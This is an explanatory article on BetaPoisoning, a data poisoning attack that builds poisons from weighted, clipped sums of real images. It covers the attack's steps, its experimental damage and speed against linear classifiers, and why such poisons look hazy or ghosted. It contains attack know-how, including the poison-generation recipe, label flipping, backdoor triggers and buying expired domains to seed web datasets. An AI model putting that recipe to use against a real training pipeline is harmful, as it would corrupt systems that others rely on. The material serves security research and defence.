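# Why data poisoning attacks that mix real images produce unrealistic samples

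## What it means to poison a dataset with mixed images

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples, called poisons, so that the trained system makes mistakes. Some attackers of image-recognition systems make poisons by multiplying each of several real images by a number, adding the results, and clipping any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. The resulting images tend to look blurred or washed out, or to show the faint overlapping outlines of several objects (ghosting). These flaws come mostly from the arithmetic, but it is much less clear whether they reveal the attack.

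The system under attack is a classifier, a program that takes an input, here an image, and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "ship". Nobody writes its rules by hand. Developers collect a training set, thousands or millions of images that each carry a label naming a class, and run a procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers fit the labels. Cinà, in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on poisoning, writes this as a search for the parameters θ that minimise

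(1/n) Σ ℓ(x_i, y_i, θ)

where x_i is one of the n training images, y_i is its label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer for x_i gets further from y_i. Afterwards the developers measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on test images that played no part in the training.

Every example enters that sum in the same way, so a planted image affects θ just as a legitimate one does. Ordinary training rests on the assumption that errors in the data are random, not deliberate. Cinà's simplest example of poisoning involves email. A company floods people's inboxes with spam that contains a competitor's name, the spam filter trains on those messages, and the competitor's genuine emails soon land in the spam folder.

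Gaining access to the data can be cheap. Large image collections often consist of web addresses, and some of their domains have expired. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, an attacker who bought such domains could have controlled 0.01% of a collection like LAION-400M, or 40,000 of 400 million images.

### Three aims an attacker can have

An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, lowers a classifier's overall accuracy until the classifier is of little use. The crudest version is label flipping, which changes only the images' labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tests label flipping on 8,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When 20% of the images were given random wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier,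 fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. The accuracy of a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94.00%, so the damage depends a good deal on the type of classifier. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) introduces BetaPoisoning, a mixing attack on linear classifiers that has the same indiscriminate aim.

A targeted attack tries to make a classifier mislabel one chosen test image, the target image, while leaving its other answers intact. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, gives the example of a classifier that reads most traffic signs correctly but mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit. For *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.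 Each attack tried to make the classifier assign one picture of a plane to one particular wrong class, with poisons making up 1% of the training set. The average success rate was 78.94%, but rather few attacks were close to it, since 58.67% succeeded in all eight of their trials and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than four trials in ten.

Backdoor attacks tie a wrong answer to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can later add to any input. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white square of 3×3 pixels into the corner of some digits, which made up 5% of the training set, and labelled them all "0". Logistic regression trained on this data classified 98.56% of other digits as "0" when they carried the square. Its accuracy on ordinary digits was 90.10%, slightly higher than without the attack.

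NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in routine performance figures because it worsens them so much. Targeted and backdoor attacks mostly don't show up there. Even when the figures reveal an attack, they do so only after training, so many defenders would rather inspect the training set beforehand and remove the poisoned samples. How a poisoned sample looks could then affect whether they find it.

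### Adding images together

A digital image is a list of numbers in a fixed range. An MNIST digit has 28×28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, each from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32×32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Researchers commonly divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Images with lists of equal length can be treated as vectors. Multiplying an image by 0.5 makes every pixel half as bright, and adding two images sums the pixels at each position.

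The general recipe for a mixing-based poison is

x_p = clip(Σ β_i x_i)

The prototypes x_1, ..., x_k are the real images in the mixture, and each β_i is the mixing weight by which the attacker multiplies x_i. The sum Σ adds the k weighted images pixel by pixel. The clip operation then sets any value below the lower limit to the lower limit and any value above the upper limit to the upper limit, which gives the poison, x_p.

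Suppose three prototypes have weights 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and their pixels at some position have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.63 + 0.48 + 0.10 = 1.21, which is brighter than white, so clipping sets it to 1. At another position the values are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, the sum is 0.17, and clipping changes nothing. A negative weight subtracts a prototype and can push the sum below 0, which clipping turns black. Clipping loses information at both ends of the range. For example, sums of 1.21 and 1.9 give the same white.

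If no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1, the sum is a weighted average, also called a convex combination. An average of numbers between 0 and 1 stays in that range, so no clipping is needed. Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images, works this way. BetaPoisoning instead allows any real numbers as weights, subject only to the limits on the finished pixels.

### Valid, photorealistic, cohesive, correctly labelled

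Clipping guarantees that x_p is valid, meaning that every pixel value is in range and a computer can store and display the image. This is a very weak guarantee, because an image made of random pixel values between 0 and 1 is as valid as a photograph, even though it looks like television static.

Photorealism also requires an image to look like something a camera or scanner could have produced. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) calls an image realistic if it is a plausible sample from a given source of images, so an MNIST digit is realistic as a scanned digit but not as a photograph of the natural world. A blurry sum of sevens should therefore be judged against other scanned sevens, not against landscapes.

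An image is cohesive if its parts fit together as one object or scene. Images that lack cohesion often lack photorealism too, which is probably why people confuse the two, but an image can lack just one of them. In *Learning a Discriminative Model for the Perception of Realism in Composite Images*, Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2015) cut objects out of photographs and replaced them with similarly shaped objects of the same category, such as one building for another. In their most careful composites, the scene usually still made sense, but mismatched light or colour revealed the edit. When they fully automated the cutting, the scenes tended not to make sense. By contrast, an unedited photograph taken through a shop window can be photorealistic but not cohesive, because the street reflected across the mannequins puts two scenes on top of each other.

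The fourth property is the label, which isn't part of the image. A poison is clean-label if its label agrees with what a person sees in the picture, and dirty-label if it contradicts it. The survey by Cinà and colleagues formally defines this by comparing the label the attacker assigns with the image's original label. A mixture of several images has no single original image, so the label has to be compared with what a person would see, and a person may see no definite class if the prototypes come from different classes. BetaPoisoning avoids this ambiguity by taking all its prototypes from one class, the imitated class, and giving the result the label of another. If a person can still recognise the imitated class in the mixture, the poison is dirty-label.

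Label agreement and realism vary independently, as a few made-up training examples show. All four have valid pixels.

| Training example | Photorealistic | Cohesive | Label agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo of a ship, labelled "frog" | yes | yes | no |
| Frog pasted into a pond scene under the wrong light, labelled "frog" | no | yes | yes |
| Frog behind glass that reflects a street, labelled "frog" | yes | no | yes |
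| Random static, labelled "frog" | no | no | no |

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker changes: the label, the input, or both. Label flipping produces the ship in the table, an unaltered picture with the wrong label. Feature collision changes only the input. The attacker alters a real image so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a neural network represents it almost as it represents the target image. *SAGE* considers clean-label attacks stealthier because each poisoned sample still matches its label. NIST adds that they are worth studying because, in practice, attackers often control the examples they submit but not the labels that someone else attaches later. A BetaPoisoning attacker changes both the image and the label, so either could look wrong.

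### Two questions, and what could answer them

Mixing images does not necessarily make the result unrealistic. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the "mixture" is one of the original photographs. The more useful question is whether the prototypes and weights used in working attacks produce unrealistic images. Even if they do, the poison is not necessarily easy to find, because an absurd image can go unnoticed among 400 million others when nobody opens the file.

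Deriving the answer from the formula gives the most secure evidence on the first question. Given the prototypes and the weights, the formula determines every pixel of the poison, and it can be used to prove general facts, such as the one about averages above. The formula alone isn't enough to predict whether a person would notice anything.

A highly probable image isn't necessarily a realistic one. Theis gives the example of a program that simulates a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads very slightly more than half the time. The single most probable series is heads every time, but anyone who saw that output would suspect a bug. So although BetaPoisoning picks its weights to place the poison where images of the imitated class lie most densely, this doesn't guarantee that the poison looks typical of that class.

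Cinà and colleagues trained classifiers on poisoned data and recorded test accuracy and running time, which is good evidence of the harm the poisons do and the computation they require. Neither they nor Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, measured how realistic the poisons look, so any claim about the images' appearance has to come from how the images are constructed or from looking at them.

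The standard direct test of whether mixed images look realistic is to show people real and artificial images and ask which is which. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) gives the success rate of the best possible guesser as ½ + ½d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if real and artificial images follow the same distribution, which leaves the guesser right half the time, and 1 if the distributions never overlap. An observer who is reliably right 70% of the time has shown that d is at least 0.4. Most claims about how poisoned images look rest on much weaker evidence. For instance, *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) treats plain pixel blends as too suspicious-looking based on an experienced researcher's judgement, not a measurement.

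People quickly spot a flaw in a single picture, but *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) points out that they miss many irregularities that exist only across a collection. A hundred poisoned images might each pass as a slightly blurry photograph and still resemble one another far more than a hundred real photographs would.

Automated detection covers that blind spot, because a program can compare every image with every other, but it cannot easily judge realism. On Zhu and colleagues' composites, their network ranked a realistic image above an unrealistic one 84% of the time, compared with 91% for people. That was a narrow task, though, and nine years later Theis still found no robust measure of realism for images in general. Instead of judging realism, the filters that Gulciftci and Gursoy built against BetaPoisoning rely on the poisons' positions, which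 are bunched together near the average of the imitated class even though the poisons carry another class's label. One of the filters flags any image whose nearest neighbours are unusually close, so it would flag a sharp, genuine photograph in the same position just as readily.

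## BetaPoisoning: how the attack works and what its experiments found

BetaPoisoning's poisoned samples cluster because of how the attack sets the mixing weights. That procedure is a shortcut, since earlier indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers had to retrain the classifier repeatedly as they searched directly for the most damaging image.

### Bilevel poisoning

An attacker who wants to lower a classifier's accuracy would ideally find the poison x_p that maximises

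L_val(θ*), where θ* minimises the training loss on the training set plus (x_p, y_p)

while every pixel stays in the valid range. Here y_p is the label the attacker gives the poison, θ* stands for the classifier's parameters after training on the poisoned data, and L_val is the loss of that classifier on clean validation images. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another: the attacker searches for an image, and each step of the search contains the victim's whole training run. As Gulciftci and Gursoy point out, the attacker has to retrain the classifier for every candidate x_p.

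*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) attacks a support vector machine (SVM) by altering a real image that has the wrong label. A linear SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary and keeps the gap between the boundary and the nearest images as wide as possible. The attack trains the SVM, makes the small change to the image's pixels that raises the validation loss fastest, and updates the SVM. It repeats this until the loss stops rising. With only 100 digits in the training set, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that this was the best result from five starting images. Without restarts, the attacker needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to do the same damage.

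Biggio and colleagues also published images of some of their poisons. A 7 labelled "1" lost the slant of its lower stroke, a 9 labelled "8" gained a rounder bottom, and a 4 labelled "0" gained a ring of noise. They describe the effect as blurring. So poisons made without mixing images can look odd too, as expected, since the bilevel problem doesn't reward realistic images.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Cinà notes that an exact solution requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, and that the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A linear classifier has one parameter per pixel value plus an offset, which makes 785 for MNIST and 3,073 for CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 calculation would take about 60 times as much work. Neural networks can have millions of parameters. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017)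 offers an approximation that takes less computation but still has to follow the victim's training. Its attack almost doubled the error of a logistic regression classifier with less than 6% poisons.

### How the attack finds its weights

Cinà and colleagues replaced the nested problem with a much easier one, which is to find the valid image x_p that maximises P(x_p | y_t). This quantity estimates how densely images of the imitated class y_t lie around x_p. Solving the problem doesn't require a classifier or the victim's training set. The attacker needs only surrogate data, a separate collection of similar images.

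1. The attacker picks the imitated class y_t and a different class y_p, whose label the poison will carry. In the experiments both choices were random.
2. The attacker draws k images of y_t at random from the surrogate data. These are the prototypes.
3. Each prototype gets a random starting weight between 0 and 1.
4. The program adds up the weighted prototypes and clips the sum to the valid range.
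5. It scores the resulting image with a kernel density estimate (KDE).
6. It changes all the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest, a method called gradient ascent, and goes back to step 4. The step size is 0.01. The loop ends when the score changes by no more than 0.00001 from one round to the next.
7. The attacker attaches the label y_p to the final image and adds it to the training data. The next poison starts from a fresh draw of prototypes.

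The score in step 5 is

P(x_p | y_t) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x_p − x‖² / h)

where the sum runs over all n surrogate images x of the imitated class, ‖x_p − x‖ is the straight-line distance between two images treated as vectors, and h is the average distance between pairs of those surrogate images. Each image contributes a number between 0 and 1 that falls off steeply with distance. If h is 10, an image at distance 5 contributes 0.08 and an image at distance 10 contributes 0.00005. A poison therefore scores well if it is fairly close to many images at once.

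In a toy example of the search, the surrogate images have one pixel each, with values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which makes h about 0.133. The prototypes are 0.4 and 0.6, with starting weights of 0.9 and 0.7. Their weighted sum is 0.36 + 0.42 = 0.78, which is brighter than any of the real images and has a score of 0.56. Lowering either weight raises the score, and the second weight falls faster because it multiplies the brighter prototype. After one step, the weights are 0.891 and 0.687, and the sum is 0.769. The search ends very near 0.5, the middle of the class, with weights of about 0.69 and 0.38.

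Those weights add up to 1.07, so the result isn't a convex combination, even though it is in the middle of the class. The search can also push individual weights below zero or above one if that raises the score. Cinà and colleagues don't report the final weights from their searches.

The search starts with fifteen random weights between 0 and 1, which add up to 7.5 on average. The first image is therefore far too bright wherever the prototypes overlap, and clipping turns much of it white. It can be so far from every real image that its score is almost zero and hardly changes when the weights do. The stopping rule, taken literally, would then end the search immediately. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem in practice, since the poisons ended up near the average of the imitated class when Gulciftci and Gursoy ran the original code with its default settings on the digits 4 and 6 and on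 planes and ships.

Gulciftci and Gursoy attribute this partly to the mixing. They argue that a linear combination of prototypes should land near the class average because the prototypes represent the class. That is true of an average of many prototypes, but not of a sum with arbitrary weights, as the overbright starting image shows. The density score is probably the main cause.

### Why a poison in the middle of a class does damage

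A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a number, adds the results and an offset, and chooses between two classes by whether the total is positive or negative. If the total is positive for every frog image in the training set, it is also positive for any average of those images. So if an attacker adds such an average labelled "ship", no linear classifier can classify both the poison and all the frogs correctly. This is why Cinà and colleagues say the attack makes the data "no longer linearly separable".

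The experiments don't strictly guarantee this. The prototypes come from the surrogate data, so the poison isn't an average of training images, and its weights needn't form an average at all. The CIFAR-10 training sets also had only 375 images, including the poisons, and each image consists of 3,072 numbers. With so many more numbers per image than images, some flat boundary can almost always fit any labelling.

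But a boundary that fits the poisons is likely to be a bad one. It can separate them from the training frogs only by relying on small accidental differences between the poisons and the average training frog. New frogs don't share those accidents, so many of them will fall on the wrong side. The classifier can instead leave the poisons misclassified and keep a sensible boundary. A setting called C controls this trade-off. A high C penalises training errors heavily, while a low C favours a simpler boundary (stronger regularisation). If this account is right, a high C should make the attack more harmful, and Cinà and colleagues found that it did for both types of classifier they tested.

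Randomly choosing a real frog image and changing its label to "ship" also puts an image labeled "ship" among the frogs. However, Cinà and colleagues expect such flips to be weaker because the chosen frog may be an unusual one in a sparse region, where the wrong label does little harm. A classifier with thousands of parameters can also use a real photograph's background and pose to treat it as a special case, whereas mixing many frogs averages most of those peculiarities away. An attacker could choose the flips more carefully, but finding the best set is NP-hard, according to the survey by Cinà and colleagues, so attackers use approximations.

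BetaPoisoning favors poisons in the middle of the class they imitate, although this isn't the theoretically best place for them. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with two clouds of points in a plane, where the bilevel objective is highest in a far corner of the plot and theirs is highest in the middle of the imitated class. They call their choice counter-intuitive and justify it mostly with experiments.

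### Accuracy and running time

Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of classes. From MNIST they used 4 vs. 0 and 9 vs. 8, with 400 training, 1,000 surrogate and 1,000 test images per pair. From CIFAR-10 they used frog vs. ship and horse vs. ship, because classifiers trained on clean data separated these pairs most accurately, with 300 training, 500 surrogate and 1,000 test images per pair. They attacked a linear SVM and logistic regression, each trained on raw pixels with C = 1 and C = 100. They compared BetaPoisoning with random label flips and two bilevel attacks, one by Biggio and colleagues against the SVM and a later adaptation of it against logistic regression. They ran every experiment five times.

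Test accuracy fell steadily as the share of poisons rose. On MNIST, BetaPoisoning did about as much damage as the bilevel attacks at C = 1 and sometimes more at C = 100. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Cinà and colleagues also tested BetaPoisoning on an SVM with three digits at a time (3, 5 and 7, then 0, 4 and 9). The bilevel attack they used handles only two classes, so they compared BetaPoisoning only with label flipping and found that BetaPoisoning did more damage.

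BetaPoisoning's shortcut can beat an attack that aims directly at the most damaging image because real bilevel searches improve the image step by step and can get stuck at a mediocre solution. The survey by Cinà and colleagues mentions the shape of the loss surface as one thing that degrades these searches. A perfect bilevel search would do at least as much damage to validation accuracy as any other choice of image, if its loss tracked accuracy exactly. The comparison therefore shows only that BetaPoisoning competes with the bilevel attacks that attackers can actually run.

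BetaPoisoning also had less information than the bilevel attacks, which used the victim's own training set, but its surrogate images came from the same collection as the training images. A real attacker might have only images that are less similar to the training images, and these experiments didn't measure how much that would weaken the attack.

The attacks differed greatly in running time. The table gives the average number of seconds each attack took to make enough poisons to fill 20% of the training set (100 for MNIST and 75 for CIFAR-10).

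| Victim and classes | Bilevel, C = 1 | BetaPoisoning, C = 1 | Bilevel, C = 100 | BetaPoisoning, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, 4 and 0 | 123 | 11 | 149 | 11 |
| SVM, 9 and 8 | 132 | 11 | 168 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, 4 and 0 | 261 | 11 | 460 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, 9 and 8 | 285 | 11 | 458 | 11 |
| SVM, frog and ship | 116 | 7 | 40 | 7 |
| SVM, horse and ship | 79 | 6 | 47 | 6 |
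| Logistic regression, frog and ship | 16,851 | 9 | 6,386 | 9 |
| Logistic regression, horse and ship | 17,789 | 7 | 7,030 | 7 |

BetaPoisoning's speed advantage was largest against logistic regression on CIFAR-10 photographs. For frogs and ships at C = 1, the bilevel attack took 4 hours and 41 minutes, or almost four minutes per poison, while BetaPoisoning took about a tenth of a second per poison. The advantage was much smaller against the SVM, falling to a factor of six for frogs and ships at C = 100.

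BetaPoisoning's times barely vary because the attack doesn't use the victim's classifier, so its calculation is the same for every victim. The bilevel times depend heavily on the classifier. Going from MNIST to CIFAR-10 multiplied the time for logistic regression by about 60 at C = 1, close to what the cubic rule predicts, but only by about 15 at C = 100. The time for the SVM didn't rise at all, probably because the attack by Biggio and colleagues inverts a matrix whose size depends on the number of training images right at the edge of the gap, not on the number of pixels in an image.

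### How many prototypes the attack needs

Because the attack mixes k prototypes, it adjusts only k weights instead of every pixel value. Cinà and colleagues varied k from 2 to 30 and measured the accuracy of an SVM with C = 1 when 15% of its training data was poisoned. They tested the digits 4 and 0, and images of frogs and ships.

More prototypes generally made stronger poisons. On MNIST, 15 prototypes were enough, so the search adjusted 15 numbers instead of 784 pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the best number of prototypes was 30, compared with 3,072 pixel values. However, 30 was also the largest number tested, so the true optimum may be higher. Accuracy was measured on the surrogate images used to build the poisons, not on fresh test images, so this result is a bit weaker than the main ones.

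More prototypes help because they give the search more ways to approach the dense middle of the class. With only two, every possible poison, before clipping, lies on the plane through those two images and the all-black image, and that plane may be far from the middle. Using 30 prototypes gives the search 30 directions to combine. An attacker could make a less muddled picture by mixing only two images, but the experiments suggest that the poison would do less harm.

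### Other density estimates and non-linear classifiers

The original attack measures density in only one way. *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models* (Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü, 2022) generalised it to four density estimators (Gaussian, Laplacian, Epanechnikov and logistic) and three ways of measuring the distance between images. The estimators differ in how quickly an image's contribution to the density shrinks with distance. For example, a Gaussian contribution never reaches zero, while an Epanechnikov contribution is exactly zero beyond a fixed distance. The choice of estimator significantly affected the damage, especially when the victim model was linear.

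No version of the attack worked well against non-linear classifiers. Gürsoy and colleagues tested it on neural networks, including multi-layer perceptrons, which pass the pixel values through several layers of simple non-linear units, and found it ineffective. They concluded that the attack gets weaker as the victim classifier becomes more complex and less linear.

This fits the explanation of why the attack works on linear classifiers. A flat boundary can't separate a small cluster of poisons from the frogs all around it, but a curved boundary can enclose the poisons in a small region labelled "ship" and leave the rest of the class alone. Few real frog photos fall in that region, because few look like an average of many frogs. The clustering that makes the poisons so harmful to a linear classifier would therefore make them easy for a neural network to isolate. Gürsoy and colleagues' results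 are consistent with this account but don't rule out others.

### How much the attack matters today

BetaPoisoning in its published form poses little threat to most modern image classifiers, because they are deep neural networks. Cinà concludes in his thesis that the applicability of such shortcuts "remains limited", and says more work is needed on larger models, attackers with less knowledge and defenders who inspect the data. In their survey, he and his colleagues also describe the search for practical indiscriminate attacks on deep networks as an open problem.

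The large share of poisoned data is another limitation. Poisons made up 20% of the training set in the timing experiments and 15% in the prototype experiments. An attacker who could alter 0.01% of a large web collection by buying expired domains would control less than a thousandth of either share. Shares of 15% to 20% are more plausible for a small dataset built from outside contributions.

Researchers still study linear classifiers, partly because their properties can be proved mathematically. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) examines how well these classifiers withstand attacks on chosen test examples. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can plant a backdoor in linear regression, linear classification and two-layer neural networks. BetaPoisoning is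 useful in this research as a fast attack for testing linear classifiers and the filters meant to protect them.

### The missing pictures

None of the main publications on BetaPoisoning includes a picture of a poison made by the attack. The figures in the original paper by Cinà and colleagues and in Cinà's thesis chapter show the two-dimensional example and accuracy curves, and neither the paper nor the chapter includes a measure of visual quality. Gulciftci and Gursoy plot their poisons only as dots on a two-dimensional map of the dataset. The survey by Cinà and colleagues has a gallery of poisoned images, including a bilevel poison with visible noise and a feature-collision poison with imperceptible noise, but none from BetaPoisoning.

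This is understandable, since the papers are about damage, speed and detection, and a linear classifier trained on raw pixels works the same way whether or not its training images look natural. But Cinà and colleagues released the code for all their experiments, and both image collections are public, so generating and inspecting a few hundred poisons would take minutes.

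## What the mathematics predicts about a weighted sum of images

Even without published pictures, the formula for a mixing-based poison predicts a good deal about how one should look. These predictions are calculated under simplifying assumptions, such as equal weights, that hold only roughly in a real attack, so the numbers only illustrate how large an effect could be.

### Averaging removes what is particular to each image

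Any frog photograph equals the average frog photograph plus a deviation. Call the class average m. It is an image in its own right, and each of its pixels is the average of that pixel over the whole class. The deviation d_i is whatever sets photograph i apart, such as the frog's pose, the background and the light. Replacing every prototype x_i with m + d_i turns the weighted sum into

Σ β_i x_i = (Σ β_i) m + Σ β_i d_i

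The weights affect the first term only through their sum. If they add up to 1, the term equals the class average, and if they add up to 1.8, it is 1.8 times as bright. In the second term, the deviations partly cancel because at any pixel some prototypes are brighter than average and others are darker.

To see how much they cancel, let σ be the standard deviation of a pixel across the class, a measure of how far its value typically is from the average. The variances (squared standard deviations) of uncorrelated quantities add up, so the second term has a standard deviation of σ√(Σ β_i²). With k equal weights of 1/k, this is σ/√k. A mix of two prototypes therefore keeps 71% of the contrast that distinguishes one image from another. A mix of 15, the number Cinà and colleagues recommend for MNIST, keeps 26%, and a mix of 30, the number they recommend for CIFAR-10, keeps 18%.

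Drawing the prototypes at random mostly guarantees that their deviations from the average are uncorrelated, because the way one randomly drawn frog photograph differs from the average doesn't help predict how the next one will. The assumption that the weights are equal is shakier, since BetaPoisoning's search sets them. For unequal weights that add up to 1, 1/Σ β_i² replaces k. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 preserve as much contrast as 2.6 equally weighted prototypes would.

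The same arithmetic applies to whole images: an equal mixture of k prototypes is about 1/√k as far from the class average as a typical real image is, and two mixtures made from separate draws are about 1/√k as far apart as two real images. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) reports an average distance of 4,838 between CIFAR-10 training images, with pixel values from 0 to 255. If that figure held within a single class, two mixtures of 30 photographs would be roughly 880 apart. The closest two of all 50,000 training images were 701 apart, so an ordinary pair of mixtures would be nearly as similar as the most similar pair of real photographs.

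The mixtures are slightly closer still because the random draws overlap. The surrogate data for frogs and ships contained 500 images, presumably about 250 of each, so two random draws of 30 frogs would share three or four. Averaging alone would therefore produce the bunching that Gulciftci and Gursoy observed, provided the weights end up fairly even and sum to about 1.

Yousefzadeh's experiments tested whether a weighted average of existing images could reproduce a new one, on a much larger scale than any attack would. For each test image, a program searched for the closest convex combination of training images, with every training image available. No test image in MNIST or CIFAR-10 had an exact match. The worst-matched CIFAR-10 image was at a distance of about 3,500 from its closest combination, almost three quarters of the average distance between two training images.

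The details missing from the combinations are more informative than the distances. The best match for one CIFAR-10 photograph mixed 26 training images, and such matches mainly lacked details related to the object in the picture. This is expected from the formula, because averaging photographs keeps what they share and loses what is particular to each. The absence of exact matches is weaker evidence, because an image consists of so many numbers that almost any new image, realistic or not, lies outside the range of possible averages. Random points lie much further outside that range than photographs do.

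### Outlines multiply as they fade

An outline in a digital image is a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels. A weighted sum of images combines these differences with the same weights as the pixel values, so every outline in prototype i also appears in the mixture, unblurred and in the same place, with β_i times its original strength. Mixing two frog images with weights of 0.5 gives two overlapping outlines, each at half strength, which is a simple case of ghosting.

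Each outline fades faster than the overall contrast. An outline usually belongs to a single prototype, so when k prototypes have equal weights, its strength falls to 1/k. The contrast falls only to 1/√k because all the prototypes contribute to it. The table shows the effect when each prototype has an edge at 10% of positions and those positions are independent across prototypes.

| Prototypes | Contrast kept | Strength of a black-to-white outline (out of 255) | Positions without any edge | Excess kurtosis of edge strengths |
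|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 255 | 90% | 8.1 |
| 2 | 71% | 127.5 | 81% | 4.0 |
| 15 | 26% | 17 | 21% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 18% | 8.5 | 4% | 0.3 |

The last column of the table gives excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when most values are close to zero and a few are extreme. Differences between neighbouring pixels in photographs have high excess kurtosis because most are small and a few are large. Levin, Zomet and Weiss, in *Learning to Perceive Transparency from the Statistics of Natural Scenes*, fitted curves of the form exp(−a x^α) to the edge strengths x in natural images. The exponent α was typically 0.7, compared with 2 for a bell curve. A symmetric distribution of this form with an exponent of 0.7 has an excess kurtosis of about 8.1, the first value in that column.

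Adding independent edges pulls their excess kurtosis towards zero. Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, and both cumulants and variances add up for independent quantities. Mixing k prototypes with weights of 1/k multiplies the fourth cumulant by k/k⁴ and the squared variance by (k/k²)², so the excess kurtosis falls to 1/k of its original value. This means the mixture has weak edges almost everywhere instead of strong edges in a few places.

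So ghosting should be most visible when there are few prototypes, or when a few of them have large weights. With 15 or 30 roughly equal weights, even an outline between pure black and pure white shrinks to a step of 17 or less out of 255, and most outlines have much less contrast to begin with. A BetaPoisoning image made from that many photographs should look hazy rather than doubled.

The mixture should also look blurred, although mixing isn't strictly blurring. Blurring an image removes its fine detail and leaves the coarse shapes. Mixing randomly drawn photographs weakens their fine and coarse deviations from the class average equally, because the weights multiply all the variances and covariances between pixels by the same number, Σ β_i². Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese (2012), in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground*, reach a similar conclusion about model images built from overlapping objects.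 Under certain conditions, making the objects transparent changes some basic image statistics only by a constant factor. A mixture probably looks blurred because no outline stands out and the underlying class average is soft.

### Why people see separate layers

Ghosting also depends on perception. The sum of two pictures could be seen as a single odd picture, or split into infinitely many other pairs of layers. To explain why people nevertheless see one particular pair, Levin and colleagues wrote a program that scores each possible split based on the total strength of the edges and corners in both layers, then selects the split with the lowest score. On a simple picture of two overlapping squares, it selected the split that people see, with one square in each layer.

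The corners matter because the one-layer and two-layer interpretations of that picture have exactly the same edges. Where the squares' outlines cross, the combined picture has corner-like points that neither square has there, so separating the squares lowers the objective function.

The program raises edge strengths to the power 0.7, in line with the statistics of real photographs, and chooses the layers that give the smallest sum. An edge of strength 1 adds 1 to the sum if it stays whole in one layer, but 2 × 0.5^0.7, or 1.23, if it is divided equally between the two layers, so each outline stays in one piece. With a power of 2, which a bell curve would imply, the divided edge adds only 0.5. When Levin and colleagues tried that power, the program split the picture into layers that people don't see.

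This explanation works better for plain images, such as handwritten digits, than for textured ones, such as frogs in grass. The program failed on nearly every sum of two real photographs except those with very little texture. Grass or gravel has edges and corners at almost every pixel, so two textured layers contain about twice as many as one, and the program left the sum as a single image. Springer and Weiss also note in *Reflection separation using guided annotation* that the assumption that edges are rare typically fails for images with significant texture. People can still notice ghosts in textured photographs, but these simple statistics don't explain how.

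### What clipping adds

A convex combination of valid images needs no clipping, so clipping can't cause haze or ghosting in it. Clipping produces different flaws, and only when the weights take the sum out of range. To see the difference, suppose two prototypes have four grey pixels each, x_1 = (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) and x_2 = (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1).

| Weights | Sum before clipping | Poison |
|---|---|---|
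| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.55, 0.45, 0.85, 0.15) | (0.55, 0.45, 0.85, 0.15) |
| 1.2 and 0.6 | (1.20, 0.60, 1.50, 0.30) | (1, 0.60, 1, 0.30) |
| 1.2 and −0.6 | (0.96, −0.36, 0.42, 0.18) | (0.96, 0, 0.42, 0.18) |

In the left half of the picture, prototype x_1 goes from bright to dark and x_2 from dark to bright. Their steps of 0.8 and 0.6 are in opposite directions, so the equal average has a step of only 0.1. In the right half, both prototypes go from bright to dark, and the average has a step of 0.7.

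Weights of 1.2 and 0.6 push two pixels above white, and clipping erases the difference between them. Across a larger area, this leaves a flat white patch. Levin and Weiss, in *User assisted separation of reflections from a single image*, encountered the same loss in a photograph where a man's cheekbone overlaps a woman's white shirt. Their method separates overlapping layers, but it can't recover structure in saturated regions from a single picture.

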